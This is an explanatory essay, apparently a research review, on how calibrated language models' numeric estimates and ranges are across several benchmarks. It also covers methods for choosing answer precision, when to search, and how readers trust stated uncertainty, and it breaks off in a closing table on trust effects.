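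The models' intervals missed the true values partly because they were in the wrong place. On the health survey's percentages, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. An interval around 18% would have to be very wide to include 40%.

The question's wording may also have contributed to the misses. The sample question uses the term "a 95% confidence interval", which in a survey report normally covers only the chance error from questioning a sample. With 500 respondents and a share of 20%, that interval extends about 3.5 percentage points either side. An interval of this kind would leave out the model's uncertainty about the survey result, which was usually larger than the sampling error. The question also doesn't define "extremely high", so some misses may reflect a different cutoff. Many of the invalid replies were requests for clarification, which seems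 sensible.

A similar test gives some support to the idea that wording matters. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and Andreas asked six models for 178 statistics, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The statistics were again calculated from Glassdoor and NHANES, and also from PitchBook, a database of company funding. The prompts told the models to express uncertainty about the population figure, not the variation between individuals. The models answered by choosing a probability distribution, such as a bell curve, and its parameters.

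For Glassdoor and NHANES, more than 80% of the true values were within two standard deviations of the best models' central estimates. That is below the 95% or so expected on a bell curve, but far above the Zagreb figures of 9 to 44%. The models were also older, with OpenAI's o4-mini among the best. The questions were different, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompt, but it suggests that the Zagreb figures aren't a fixed property of language models.

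Renda and colleagues also compared the models' estimates with estimates from small random samples of the same data. On average, the models were about as accurate as a sample of five people, jobs or companies. When the models stated greater certainty, their errors tended to be smaller on the health questions, but not reliably on salaries or company funding. A narrow range may therefore indicate a more accurate estimate on some subjects but not on others.

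### Forecasts with access to news

The intervals in QuantSightBench did much better. Qin and Andriushchenko built its 1,000 questions from news articles. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. They chose models whose documented knowledge cutoffs were before September 2025 and gave them a tool for searching about 320,000 earlier articles. One question was about the shortfall in the world's silver supply in 2025, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces.

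The coverage of the 90% intervals included:

| Model | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on each figure is roughly 2.5 to 3 points. The gap between the best model and 90% is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the next few models could easily change in another test.

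The models widened their intervals when their estimates were further from the truth, so the widths give some indication of accuracy. But wider intervals didn't always mean better coverage. Sonnet 4.5's intervals were fairly wide and still missed a third of the answers. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 had about the same coverage, but GPT-5.1 had a clearly better score.

The intervals contained the truth less often when the answer was a large number. For most models, they contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and for several models less than half. It is unclear how far this applies to populations and budgets, because the size of a number depends on its unit. Portugal's population is in the hardest group when written as 10,700,000 but in a much easier one when written as 10.7 million. Some of the misses on large numbers may come from confusing thousands,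 millions and billions, and a log score also penalizes these errors heavily.

In ordinary conversation, people rarely ask for an interval at a specific confidence level. When the prompt didn't specify a level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%, and both models' scores got much worse. So a range that an assistant volunteers is probably narrower than one it gives when asked for a 90% interval.

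### Why the results differ so much

The three main tests can't be ranked by how bad their models were:

| | FermiEval | Zagreb study | QuantSightBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2025 | April 2026 | April 2026 |
| Questions | 500 rough estimates | 400 population statistics | 1,000 forecasts |
| Source of information | Memory | Memory | News search |
| Nominal level | 99% | 95% | 90% |
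| Coverage | About 65% on average | 9–44% | 61.5–79.1% |

Differences between the models tested explain little of the gap in coverage between the Zagreb study and QuantSightBench, since both tested Opus 4.5. Its 95% intervals contained the true value for 42.6% of the population statistics in the Zagreb study, while its 90% intervals did so for 65 to 73% of the forecasts in QuantSightBench when the prompt included background information.

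The kind of number matters more. A forecast about the news can usually start from a recent value or an official target. A percentage calculated for one group in one survey often has no such starting point, and a model that has learned the national average must still estimate how far the group departs from it. Hobor and colleagues cite research by Wen and colleagues in which larger models were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. The same model could therefore appear underconfident on one test and overconfident on another.

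Some of the questions also required little forecasting. Besides the silver question, Qin and Andriushchenko give two other examples. One asks how much money a year rich countries have agreed to provide for climate projects by 2035. The countries agreed on 300 billion dollars in November 2024, so a model could have learned the answer in training. The other asks for the death toll of the Air India crash of June 2025 as confirmed by October. News reports gave the final figure of 260 within weeks, well within the period that the article collection covers. The researchers tried to filter out questions that a model could answer by recall, but these examples suggest that some remained.

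Access to information also improved coverage, though less than one might conclude from the table. Adding background text to the question generally improved it, and letting models search helped further, most for GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 and much less for the leading models. Coverage was about 86% on questions where a model searched once and 65% where it searched five times. The extra searches probably didn't cause the drop, since models search more when a question is hard.

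FermiEval's answers are too coarse for a direct comparison to make much sense. A range of 10⁶ to 10⁷ would be an almost useless answer to a question about Portugal's population, but it is one of the narrowest intervals the test allows.

None of the three coverage rates carries over directly to an assistant that states last year's population of a large country from memory. The figure is common in its training data, which should make it easier than the Zagreb statistics, but the assistant has no news search to help with changes since that data was collected.

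### Reasoning effort and web search

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. Hobor and colleagues compared low, medium and high settings and found no consistent gain from more reasoning. Across the models, the intervals became wider, but the share that contained the truth didn't change significantly.

The results behind that average differed by model. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium, then barely changed at higher effort. Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23% at every effort level. DeepSeek's reasoning model appeared to get worse with more effort, but at low effort it used up its allowance before answering on 89% of the questions, and the ones it did answer were probably easier.

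In QuantSightBench, more reasoning mostly improved coverage. These results come from prompts that included background information:

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not tested | 65.0% |

Only Opus 4.5 had a large gain, of seven points, and its coverage was still more than 17 points below the target. Renda and colleagues also tested models working from memory and found that effort made no important difference.

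A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps when the model has relevant information to work with. With background text, it can compare past values, identify a trend and consider what might interrupt that trend. If it has never learned how common a condition is in a certain age group, longer reasoning won't supply the number. Opus 4.5's results fit this explanation well, since more effort helped it on the forecasts but not on the population statistics.

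The Zagreb team also ran a small trial of web search, which made the estimates worse overall. Estimates made with search were better than the same model's estimates from memory in only 39.8% of comparisons. Search raised Sonnet 4.5's median error by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's fell by about half, but on only 32 questions, and the change wasn't statistically significant.

This result is preliminary. The trial used 25 questions from each source, and the paper lists six models in the description of the method but four in the results. The team concludes that search hurts models that are already accurate and may help weaker ones. Their figures make that doubtful, because at low effort Sonnet 4.5 had a larger median percentage error than GPT-5.2 in the main test.

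A simpler explanation is that these statistics don't appear on any web page, so a search is likely to find a similar figure instead, such as one for another age group or a different definition of high blood pressure. The model may then rely more on the published number than on its own estimate. The trial measured errors but not coverage, so it doesn't show whether the models widened their intervals when the page didn't quite match the question.

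### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

Overconfidence alone doesn't explain why coverage in FermiEval stayed flat when models were asked for more certainty. If a model's intervals were always half as wide as they should be, and its errors followed a bell curve, its 90% intervals would contain the truth 59% of the time and its 99% intervals 80%, so coverage would still rise with the requested confidence level.

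Epstein and colleagues propose that a model sees only part of its own belief each time it answers, as if through a tunnel. Their hypothesis works like this:

1. From what it has learned, the model forms a belief about the answer. Say it considers every population from 10 to 11 million equally likely. A correct 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end and runs from 10.05 to 10.95 million.
2. In any one reply, the model has access to only a continuous slice of that belief, holding a share *β* of the probability. If *β* is 0.65, the slice might run from 10.10 to 10.75 million. Its position is random and differs from reply to reply.
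3. The model treats the slice as its whole belief and leaves out 5% at each end of it. Its answer is about 10.13 to 10.72 million, which is much too narrow.

If the full belief is well calibrated, it follows that

coverage = *β* × nominal level

As the requested level approaches 100%, coverage approaches *β* and stops there. With *β* set to 0.65, to match the observed plateau, the hypothesis compares with the alternative of half-width intervals as follows:

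| Level requested | Perception tunnel | Intervals half as wide as they should be | GPT-4o-mini in FermiEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 26% | not tested |
| 90% | 59% | 59% | 63% |
| 95% | 62% | 67% | 59% |
| 99% | 64% | 80% | 64% |

The tunnel explanation clearly fits better. It also fits the QuantSightBench results, where models gave wider intervals when asked for higher confidence levels (80%, 90% and 95%), but the share of intervals containing the truth fell further below the requested level as that level rose.

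Another finding supports the idea that a model's belief is broader than the interval it states. Epstein and colleagues built intervals from the probabilities GPT-4o-mini gave to different whole-number answers, instead of asking it for bounds. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels. These intervals were wide, though, and at the 90% level they scored worse on average than the stated ones.

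But the plateau could also have simpler causes. The model may ignore the percentage in the prompt. And because FermiEval accepts only whole powers of ten, a 90% interval and a 99% interval can easily round to the same two numbers.

Testing confidence levels below 90% would help tell these explanations apart. If the tunnel explanation is right, 50% intervals should contain the truth about half as often as 99% intervals. If the model ignores the level, both should contain the truth about equally often.

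Existing results from Bahaj and colleagues go against the hypothesis. The formula predicts that coverage at the 60% level should be about 63% of coverage at the 95% level. For GPT-4o-mini on general-knowledge questions, that means 42% coverage at the 60% level, but actual coverage was 69%. One possible defence is that the hypothesis concerns beliefs spread over a range, while many of those questions have an exact answer that the model can either recall or not. If it recalls the answer with confidence, its interval will include that answer at any level.

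Repeated answers can also test the hypothesis. If each reply shows a different slice of the belief, the intervals should vary and together reveal the full belief. Epstein and colleagues prove that, if the hypothesis holds, asking for a 90% interval many times and taking the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds recovers the correct interval. In the population example, this gives exactly 10.05 to 10.95 million. They report no experiment that tests this method.

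Bahaj and colleagues did something close. They took three of GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals for the same question and used the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. If a single interval covers *c* and the slices move as the hypothesis describes, the combined interval should cover *c* + (1 − *c*/0.9)/2 on average:

| Questions | One interval | Three combined, predicted | Three combined, actual |
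|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 19% | 58% | 35% |
| Medicine | 60% | 77% | 71% |
| General knowledge | 68% | 80% | 76% |

Combining the intervals helped, so they do vary, but less than the hypothesis requires. The shortfall is modest except in finance, where the model probably had no sound estimate to recover.

Other evidence suggests that the belief itself can be wrong. Claude Sonnet 3.5's repeated answers about past inflation agreed closely with one another even when all of them were too high. Under the tunnel hypothesis, they would have scattered around the right value. The hypothesis may well describe part of what happens when a model makes a rough estimate, but it can't explain a number that the model has learned incorrectly.

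### Older figures and newer models

None of the three main tests repeats a question about the same figure at different ages to check whether the intervals widen enough. The Zagreb questions concern fixed periods in the past, and many of FermiEval's answers don't depend on the date. QuantSightBench tests forecasts a few months ahead but doesn't report how coverage changes with the forecast horizon. No published study appears to have run this test on real statistics, though a few come close.

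*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* asks the same question every hour, for example about March inflation from the end of March until the official release on 10 April. Its agents search the web, so their information improves as the release approaches, whereas the information of a model answering from memory gets older. The main evaluation also scores single numbers, so it can't show whether ranges had the right width.

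*A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, an engineer's account of tests on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models, includes questions that differ only in the year they ask about. For these questions, the models' ratings of their confidence in each answer had no correlation with accuracy. This suggests that models may not recognize which years they know poorly, but the test covered only eight topics and used confidence ratings rather than intervals.

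A model's interval can miss the truth because the model relies on an old figure. For *Calibration Inversion and Data-Freshness Govern AI Reliability in Indeterminate Domains* (2026), Pandit, Pandit and Pandit asked six consumer apps in February and March 2026 for 90% intervals for the next day's share indexes, gold and bitcoin prices, temperatures and cricket scores. In three of four sessions, DeepSeek put the S&P 500 at 6,015 to 6,068 when it was between 6,840 and 6,901. It presented these intervals as forecasts for the next day, although they matched the index's level several months earlier. Their width suited one day's movement, but they were 12% too low.

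Overall coverage in that test ranged from 29% for Perplexity to 84% for Claude. These figures are weak evidence because each app had only six sessions. The table also lists a 4% success rate for Gemini on the S&P 500, which isn't possible with so few predictions.

Results for models released in the second half of 2026 are scarce. *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know* covers six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its author asked each model for a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile estimate of the number of species in various groups of birds, which changes as biologists split and merge species. Sonnet 5 appeared better calibrated on groups that biologists agree about, and Opus 4.8 on disputed ones. But each model answered only 54 questions, and the author estimates that telling these two apart would take more than 3,000.

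*ForecastBench-Sim* (November 2026) tests models including Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on forecasts about simulated worlds, such as the strategy game Freeciv. It reports how performance changes as outcomes get further away, which is the closest thing to an age test for recent models. On its measure for tail probabilities, where lower is better, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 0.27 for outcomes at turn 90 to 0.66 at turn 210. Fable's rose from 0.18 to 0.29, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose only from 0.15 to 0.17. On the measure for mid-range probabilities, performance did not generally decline with distance.

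These scores suggest that some strong recent models misjudge unlikely outcomes more as they look further ahead, though the scores come from a game rather than national statistics and aren't coverage rates. An interval's ends depend on how the model judges unlikely outcomes, so a model with this weakness could give a sound range for a figure from last month and a much too narrow one for a figure from three years ago.

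## Choosing between a single number, a rounded number, a range and a search

A model whose ranges miss the true value too often could widen them all, but then its answers would be less useful. People face the same trade-off when they estimate from memory. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster had participants in three studies rank precise and coarse estimates of the same quantity.

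Yaniv and Foster (1997) report in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* that one question asked participants to compare two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. The estimates were 140 to 150 and 50 to 300, and participants were also shown the correct answer, 159. Although only the second range contains 159, 90% of participants thought the first was better.

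The participants' preference for the narrow range matches the interval score at the 90% level, where the narrow range scores 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 and the wide one scores 250 (lower is better). At the 95% level, the penalty for a miss doubles, so the narrow range scores 370 and the wide one is better. The better estimate therefore depends on how much a miss matters. The participants also knew the true value when they chose, so their preference may not match what they would want before making a decision.

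People who give estimates also favour precision. In one of the 1997 experiments, 43 people gave 95% intervals for 42 quantities, and only 43% of the intervals contained the true value. To reach 95%, the median participant would have had to make every interval 17 times as wide. An estimate of 200 to 260 million for the US population would become −280 to 740 million. Yaniv and Foster think people avoid very wide ranges partly because listeners dislike them. Listeners, including an assistant's users, notice a vague answer at once but may discover an error only much later.

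One simple rule is to give the most precise answer that you are, say, 80% sure of. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, point out that this can produce absurd answers. Someone with no idea when Disney's *Snow White* came out might have to say "sometime between 1880 and 1970". They therefore propose a second condition, that the answer must be reasonably informative. In their experiments, people with poor knowledge of a subject often gave narrower answers than their own confidence justified. When people know too little to meet both conditions, they can say "I don't know", and an assistant can also search.

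### Rounding as an unstated range

"About 10 million" implies a range without stating it. If the speaker rounded to the nearest million, the range is 9.5 to 10.5 million. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) treats rounded data this way, so a measurement of 1.2 stands for any value from 1.15 up to 1.25.

In conversation, the width is less clear. A listener could take "about 10 million" to mean 9.5 to 10.5 million or 5 to 15 million, and the phrase gives no probability for either. The listener can still infer something about the likely error. In Yaniv and Foster's experiments, people gave wider ranges when their errors were larger, with average correlations of 0.71 to 0.82. Yaniv and Foster suggest reading such a range as a guide to the size of the error rather than as an interval that contains the truth 95% of the time.

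An assistant that gives Portugal's population as 10,749,635 implies that it knows the number to the last person. "About 10.7 million" implies a range of 10.65 to 10.75 million, which excludes the newer count of 11.42 million for the end of 2025. "About 11 million" implies a range of 10.5 to 11.5 million, which includes both counts.

That success was partly luck, because rounding has fixed steps. If the old count had been 10.45 million, rounding to the nearest million would have implied 9.5 to 10.5 million, and a 6% upward revision would have put the new count well outside that range. A stated range can extend as far as needed in either direction. A rounded number is shorter and easier to remember than a range, but it works best when all the plausible values fit within one step.

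### Scoring answers at several levels of detail

Researchers have studied this choice mostly with names, dates and places. Standard tests of factual knowledge accept an answer at only one level of detail. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, introduced GRANOLA QA, which accepts several. If the question is where Fiona Lewis was born, Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England all count as accurate. A separate informativeness score gives the finest answer 1 and coarser ones less:

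informativeness = exp(−*λ* × number of levels above the finest)

Here *λ* controls how quickly the value falls.

Yona and colleagues also proposed decoding with response aggregation (DRAG), which samples several answers and asks a model to state what they have in common. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for the birth date of a professor named Mark Bils, it gave 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three answers had the year 1958, which was correct.

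In tests of two of Google's PaLM 2 models, from 2023, on about 12,000 questions, accepting coarser answers raised measured accuracy by about 5 percentage points with ordinary answers and by nearly 20 with DRAG. Telling the medium-sized model to say "I don't know" when unsure reduced its errors about as much as DRAG did, but the model then declined about 20% of the questions, compared with 7% under DRAG.

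Models using DRAG stayed fairly accurate even on obscure subjects when coarser answers were accepted. They often had general knowledge of these subjects but lacked the details. The same may be true of statistics. A model could correctly put a district's population at a few hundred thousand without being able to give the exact count. But coarse answers are easier to guess, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. A model could guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name, and a population "between 1 and 100 million" is right for most countries.

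### Training a model to choose the level of detail

DRAG needs several samples every time a user asks a question. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, a paper from November, trained models to choose the right level of detail in a single answer. Their main data were the birth and death dates and places of 1,640 well-known people. They built the training examples separately for each model:

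1. Ask the model each question 20 times.
2. Find the finest value that at least 16 of the answers share. Answers with different days may share a year, and answers with different cities may share a country.
3. Use that value as the training target, whether or not it is correct.
4. If at least 16 answers are usable but no value reaches the threshold, use "I don't know" as the target.

They also added a few dozen examples on other subjects, such as who founded an organisation.

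To judge the results, Ellinger and Groh gave each answer a utility. It is 0 for no answer, −1 for a wrong answer and *G* for a correct one, where

*G* = log(prior uncertainty / remaining uncertainty) / log(prior uncertainty / finest uncertainty)

For dates, the prior uncertainty is 1,000 years and the finest precision is one day. A correct century scores 0.18, a decade 0.36, a year 0.54, a month 0.73 and an exact day 1.

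The results before and after training were as follows, with utility multiplied by 100:

| Model | Accuracy, dates | Utility, dates | Accuracy, places | Utility, places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 13.8% → 56.0% | −73.5 → 3.5 | 31.1% → 47.6% | −34.1 → 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% → 69.5% | −23.8 → 29.6 | 44.1% → 31.9% | −12.0 → 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.0% → 70.1% | 20.0 → 37.5 | 40.2% → 65.4% | −19.3 → 12.5 |
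| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% → 62.6% | −2.6 → 15.5 | 59.5% → 61.0% | 19.2 → 16.5 |

Training improved accuracy and utility on dates for all four models, but the results for places were mixed. Ministral's accuracy on places fell, while its utility rose because it made far fewer errors. The paper's figures imply that Ministral answered about 56% of the questions wrongly before training and 6% after, but that it then gave no answer to about 62%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for errors. If wrong answers scored 0 instead of −1, training would have lowered all four models' scores for places.

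A simpler method did surprisingly well. Ellinger and Groh took the untrained models' answers and removed any detail finer than a fixed level, such as the year. They chose the level that gave the highest utility on the test questions, which gave this method an advantage. Cutting Ministral's dates to the year raised accuracy from 38% to 75%. Training gave higher utility for the three smaller models, though only barely for LFM on dates. For Gemma, the largest, the fixed level was better on both dates and places. An assistant based on a strong model might therefore do well with a fixed rounding rule for each kind of statistic.

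Under the utility rule, answering is better than silence only if the chance of being right is above 1/(1 + *G*), which is 50% for an exact date, 65% for a year and 85% for a century. Vaguer answers require more certainty because they have a smaller reward when right but the same penalty when wrong. The training rule instead uses a single threshold of 16 out of 20 for every level of precision.

Ellinger and Groh tested dates and places, not quantities that change. All 20 answers about Portugal's population could agree on an outdated count, and the training would then teach the model to state that count precisely. Even with fixed facts, agreement can be misleading. Gemma gave 1898 as the chemist Harold Urey's birth year in all 20 samples, but the correct year is 1893.

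Their fixed levels also work poorly for numbers, because estimates of 10.4 and 10.6 million differ by only 2% but round to different millions. A better method for quantities would be to build a range from the samples, then widen it for drift and for errors the samples share.

### Vaguer answers with a statistical guarantee

Agreement among a model's answers doesn't show how often they are right. In the 2025 conference paper *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme measured how often answers were right using questions with known answers. They sampled 100 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B and had another model group those with the same meaning. Starting from the most common answer, they added similar ones to form larger and larger sets, and had a model write a vaguer statement to describe each set.

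The most common answer to the question of where Pepi Litman was born was Kyiv, which was wrong. The vaguer answer "a major cultural and historical centre in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, but dropping "central or eastern" made it correct.

The remaining choice is how many of the 100 sampled answers a set must contain. Jiang and colleagues chose this with a procedure called Learn-Then-Test, which uses the known answers to find a setting such that

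*P*(error rate ≤ *ε*) ≥ 1 − *α*

With *ε* at 20% and *α* at 10%, the procedure has at least a 90% chance of choosing a setting whose long-run error rate is 20% or less.

When set to give vaguer answers, this small model was right more often than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions on which GPT-4o scored 38.2%. But GPT-4o's answers were more specific, so the two models' answers were not equally useful. The vaguer answers also did better than a fairer baseline, the same small model declining to answer when unsure.

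The method should be simpler for numbers, because a larger set is a wider range around the most common answer. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to any single answer, and it holds only if new questions resemble the ones with known answers. When statistics change over time, they may not.

Answers about an economy often contain several numbers, some more certain than others. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) split long answers into separate claims and made only the uncertain ones vaguer. On biographies by GPT-5.2, the average error rate across different amounts of retained detail was 36% lower than when they deleted the uncertain claims instead.

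In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller advantage. They scored 11,705 claims by GPT-5.4 with a utility that also subtracts 1 for each unsupported claim. The original answers averaged 0.846. Deleting doubtful claims raised the average to 0.902, and replacing some of them with vaguer ones raised it to 0.913. Most of the claims were already sound, so there was little room for improvement.

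### The same rule for a population

The following example applies Ellinger and Groh's utility to a quantity that changes. Its probabilities are made up, and nobody has tested it on real statistics.

Suppose a user knows only that a country has fewer than 100 million people, and that no range narrower than 0.1 million would be of any further use. The value of a correct range is then

*G* = log(100 / width) / log(100 / 0.1)

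with widths in millions. The assistant can choose among three widths:

| Width of range | Chance of being correct | Value if correct | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 million | 0.30 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| 1 million | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 million | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The range in the middle row scores 0.90 × 0.67 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.50, which makes it the best choice. The narrowest range is worse than no answer because it would be wrong 70% of the time. It would beat the middle range only if the assistant were more than 75% sure of it.

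The result depends on the penalty for an error and on what the user already knows. If the penalty were more than 3 instead of 1, the widest range would be best. For someone who knows that the population is between 5 and 15 million, a range 10 million wide adds nothing.

The utility rule suits quantities less well than names or places in one respect, because it penalizes every miss equally. A range of 9.5 to 10.5 million loses one point whether the truth is 10.51 million or 60 million. The interval score handles this better because its penalty grows with the distance between the range and the truth. But it requires choosing a confidence level first, which the utility rule does not.

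The rule also favours fairly wide ranges. In the earlier worked example, the central estimate was 10.3 million with a typical error of about 0.17 million. If errors follow a bell curve, the utility is highest for a range about 0.9 million wide, which is close to a 99% interval, compared with about 0.6 million for a 90% interval. Doubling the width lowers the value of a correct answer by only 0.1, so widening the range increases the utility until misses become rare.

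### What the user needs the number for

The right width for a range depends on the quantity. Ackerman and Goldsmith note that a range 100 wide would be far too precise for the population of New York and far too coarse for the number of players on a hockey team. The right width can also depend on what the user plans to do with the number.

For a school essay, "about 11 million" is probably precise enough for Portugal's population. In the example above, that would mean treating 1 million as the narrowest useful width for a range. The middle range would then be worth 0.8 out of a possible 1, so a search could add little.

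A loan decision can require much more precision. A loan of €200,000 over 30 years costs about €843 a month at 3% interest and €955 at 4%. A borrower who can pay at most €900 a month can't tell from a range of 3 to 4% whether the loan is affordable. A range of 3.0 to 3.2% is narrow enough, because the payment would then be at most €865.

Users sometimes ask only whether a number is above or below a threshold. A range of 10.5 to 11.5 million is enough to say that Portugal has more than 10 million people, but not whether it has more than 11 million. However wide or narrow the range is, it settles the question only if the threshold falls outside it. The assistant should answer such questions with yes, no or uncertain, and can add the range as the reason.

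Users often don't say why they want a number, but an assistant can sometimes tell from the wording how exact it needs to be. "What rate should I enter" suggests less room for error than "roughly how many". If the purpose is unclear and a mistake could have serious consequences, the assistant can ask, or just look the number up.

### When to search

An assistant should search when the range it can honestly give from memory is too wide for the user's decision and a source could narrow it. If the range is already narrow enough, the assistant can answer at once. If no source could narrow it enough, the assistant should give its best range and explain that the available figures aren't precise enough to settle the question.

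In the earlier worked examples, the price range became too wide for almost any decision within a month, so the assistant should look up the current price. The population range was still narrow enough for an essay after two and a half years, but not for calculating output per head to within 1%.

Whether a model's knowledge of a number is sufficient depends on how much error the user can accept. The same remembered figure for Portugal's population can be sufficient for one user and not for another. *AdaSearch* (2025) has a model first judge, yes or no, whether its knowledge is sufficient, without specifying how much error is acceptable.

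Searching every time would avoid this judgment, but it has drawbacks. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but lowered models' accuracy in declining unanswerable ones by 12.8%. Models kept searching for answers that didn't exist. A deep-research setting cost more than 221 times as much as the basic one on the paper's measure of cost. A request for today's exact population is partly unanswerable, since no office has counted people today, and an assistant that searches might present last year's count as the current one.

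Searches can also return the wrong number, as the tests described earlier show. In the population example, leaving aside the time and effort of searching, looking up the exact figure is better than giving the one-million range only if the search returns the right figure more than 75% of the time. A search for a headline number on a well-known official page is probably that reliable, but a search that turns up several revised versions of a number may not be.

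The rule also depends on the model's ranges being well calibrated. If they are too narrow, as most tests suggest, the model will search too rarely. Until its calibration improves, an assistant should look up prices and interest rates by default and use the rule mainly for quantities that change slowly.

### Evasive ranges and misleading numbers

One objection to ranges is that they let an assistant avoid being wrong by saying very little. Measures that put correctness first reward this. Ellinger and Groh also compared pairs of answers under a rule that preferred correct answers to incorrect ones and used detail only to break ties. Generic answers such as "an author" won more often than they lost against every model, trained or untrained. Similarly, replacing the smallest model's dates with just the century gave 87% accuracy but a utility of only 3.4 out of 100.

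A good measure must therefore also reward narrow ranges, as the interval score and the utility rule do. Under the utility rule, a range that only repeats what the user already knew earns nothing. The objection is fair, though, when the user needs an exact figure that the assistant could easily look up, because a range from memory is then a poor substitute for a search.

A single number can hide uncertainty, but it isn't always misleading. If someone asks what population Portugal's statistics office reported in June 2025, the right answer is 10,749,635, and a range would only obscure it. Many calculations also need one number as input. But if an assistant gives 10,749,635 as Portugal's population today, the extra digits imply an accuracy the estimate doesn't have.

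Ranges can also make users too confident in their plans, because models' 90% ranges usually contain the true value less than 90% of the time. A rounded number such as "about 11 million" is less informative, but it doesn't include a probability. An assistant should therefore attach a percentage to a range only if someone has checked how often its ranges at that level contain the true value.

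## Wording the answer and how readers take it

Once an assistant has decided how precise to be, it still has to word the answer. An answer about a number that changes over time can include:

- a central value, for users who need a single number
- the reference date of the figure behind it
- a range, with its nominal level if someone has checked the assistant's coverage at that level
- the main reason for doubt
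- a place to find the latest figure

Few questions call for all of these, but leaving one out limits what the user can do with the answer.

### One question answered four ways

Suppose again that a user asks in early December 2026 how many people live in Portugal. The assistant can't search, and the last count it remembers is 10,749,635 for the end of 2024. It could give any of these invented answers:

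| Form | Answer | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare number | "Portugal has 10,749,635 inhabitants." | Copy it |
| Vague disclaimer | "Portugal has about 10.7 million inhabitants, but my information may be out of date." | Wonder whether to check it |
| Range without a date | "Portugal has between 10.5 and 11.5 million inhabitants." | Tell that the population is above 10 million |
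| Dated estimate with a range | "Portugal probably has about 11 million inhabitants now, and very likely between 10.5 and 11.5 million. The last official count I know of was 10.75 million, at the end of 2024, and a change of method may have altered it since. INE, the national statistics office, publishes the latest figure." | Use the estimate, judge whether it is precise enough, update it or check it |

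A user who gets only the number will probably assume it is current, although it is 23 months old and the statistics office has since replaced it.

The disclaimer warns the user but doesn't show whether the figure is one month old or ten years old. Naming the knowledge cutoff can make things worse. If the assistant adds that its knowledge ends in February 2026, the user may assume the count is from that month, when it is actually 14 months older.

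The undated range is better, since it includes the latest official count of 11.42 million. But the user can't tell whether the range describes today or the end of 2024. Someone who finds it in their notes in 2030 won't know how much growth to add.

With the last answer, a user who looks up the official figure will find it within the range and will already know a likely reason for the jump. The answer is long for a casual question, though. For a school essay, "about 11 million (the last count I know of was 10.75 million, at the end of 2024)" is enough.

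Giving a date for a figure helps only if the date is right. Kim and colleagues found that models often give a correct answer with a wrong date. If a model is uncertain of the date, it could give an approximate one, such as "around 2024".

### Numeric ranges and verbal warnings

Experts and journalists often worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments and one on the live BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

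In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 for unemployment. A third group saw the estimate without a range, and read that "there is some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

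Trust in the number averaged 4.52 out of 7 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The small drop for the range could be due to chance, but the drop for the warning was too large for that.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020 (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. The range was 10 to 34%, and the verbal warning was almost the same as before.

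The table shows how much each form changed trust compared with giving only the number, in standard deviations of the participants' ratings. The 2020 figures pool the four online experiments.

| Study | Trust in number, range | Trust in number, warning | Trust in source, range | Trust in source, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
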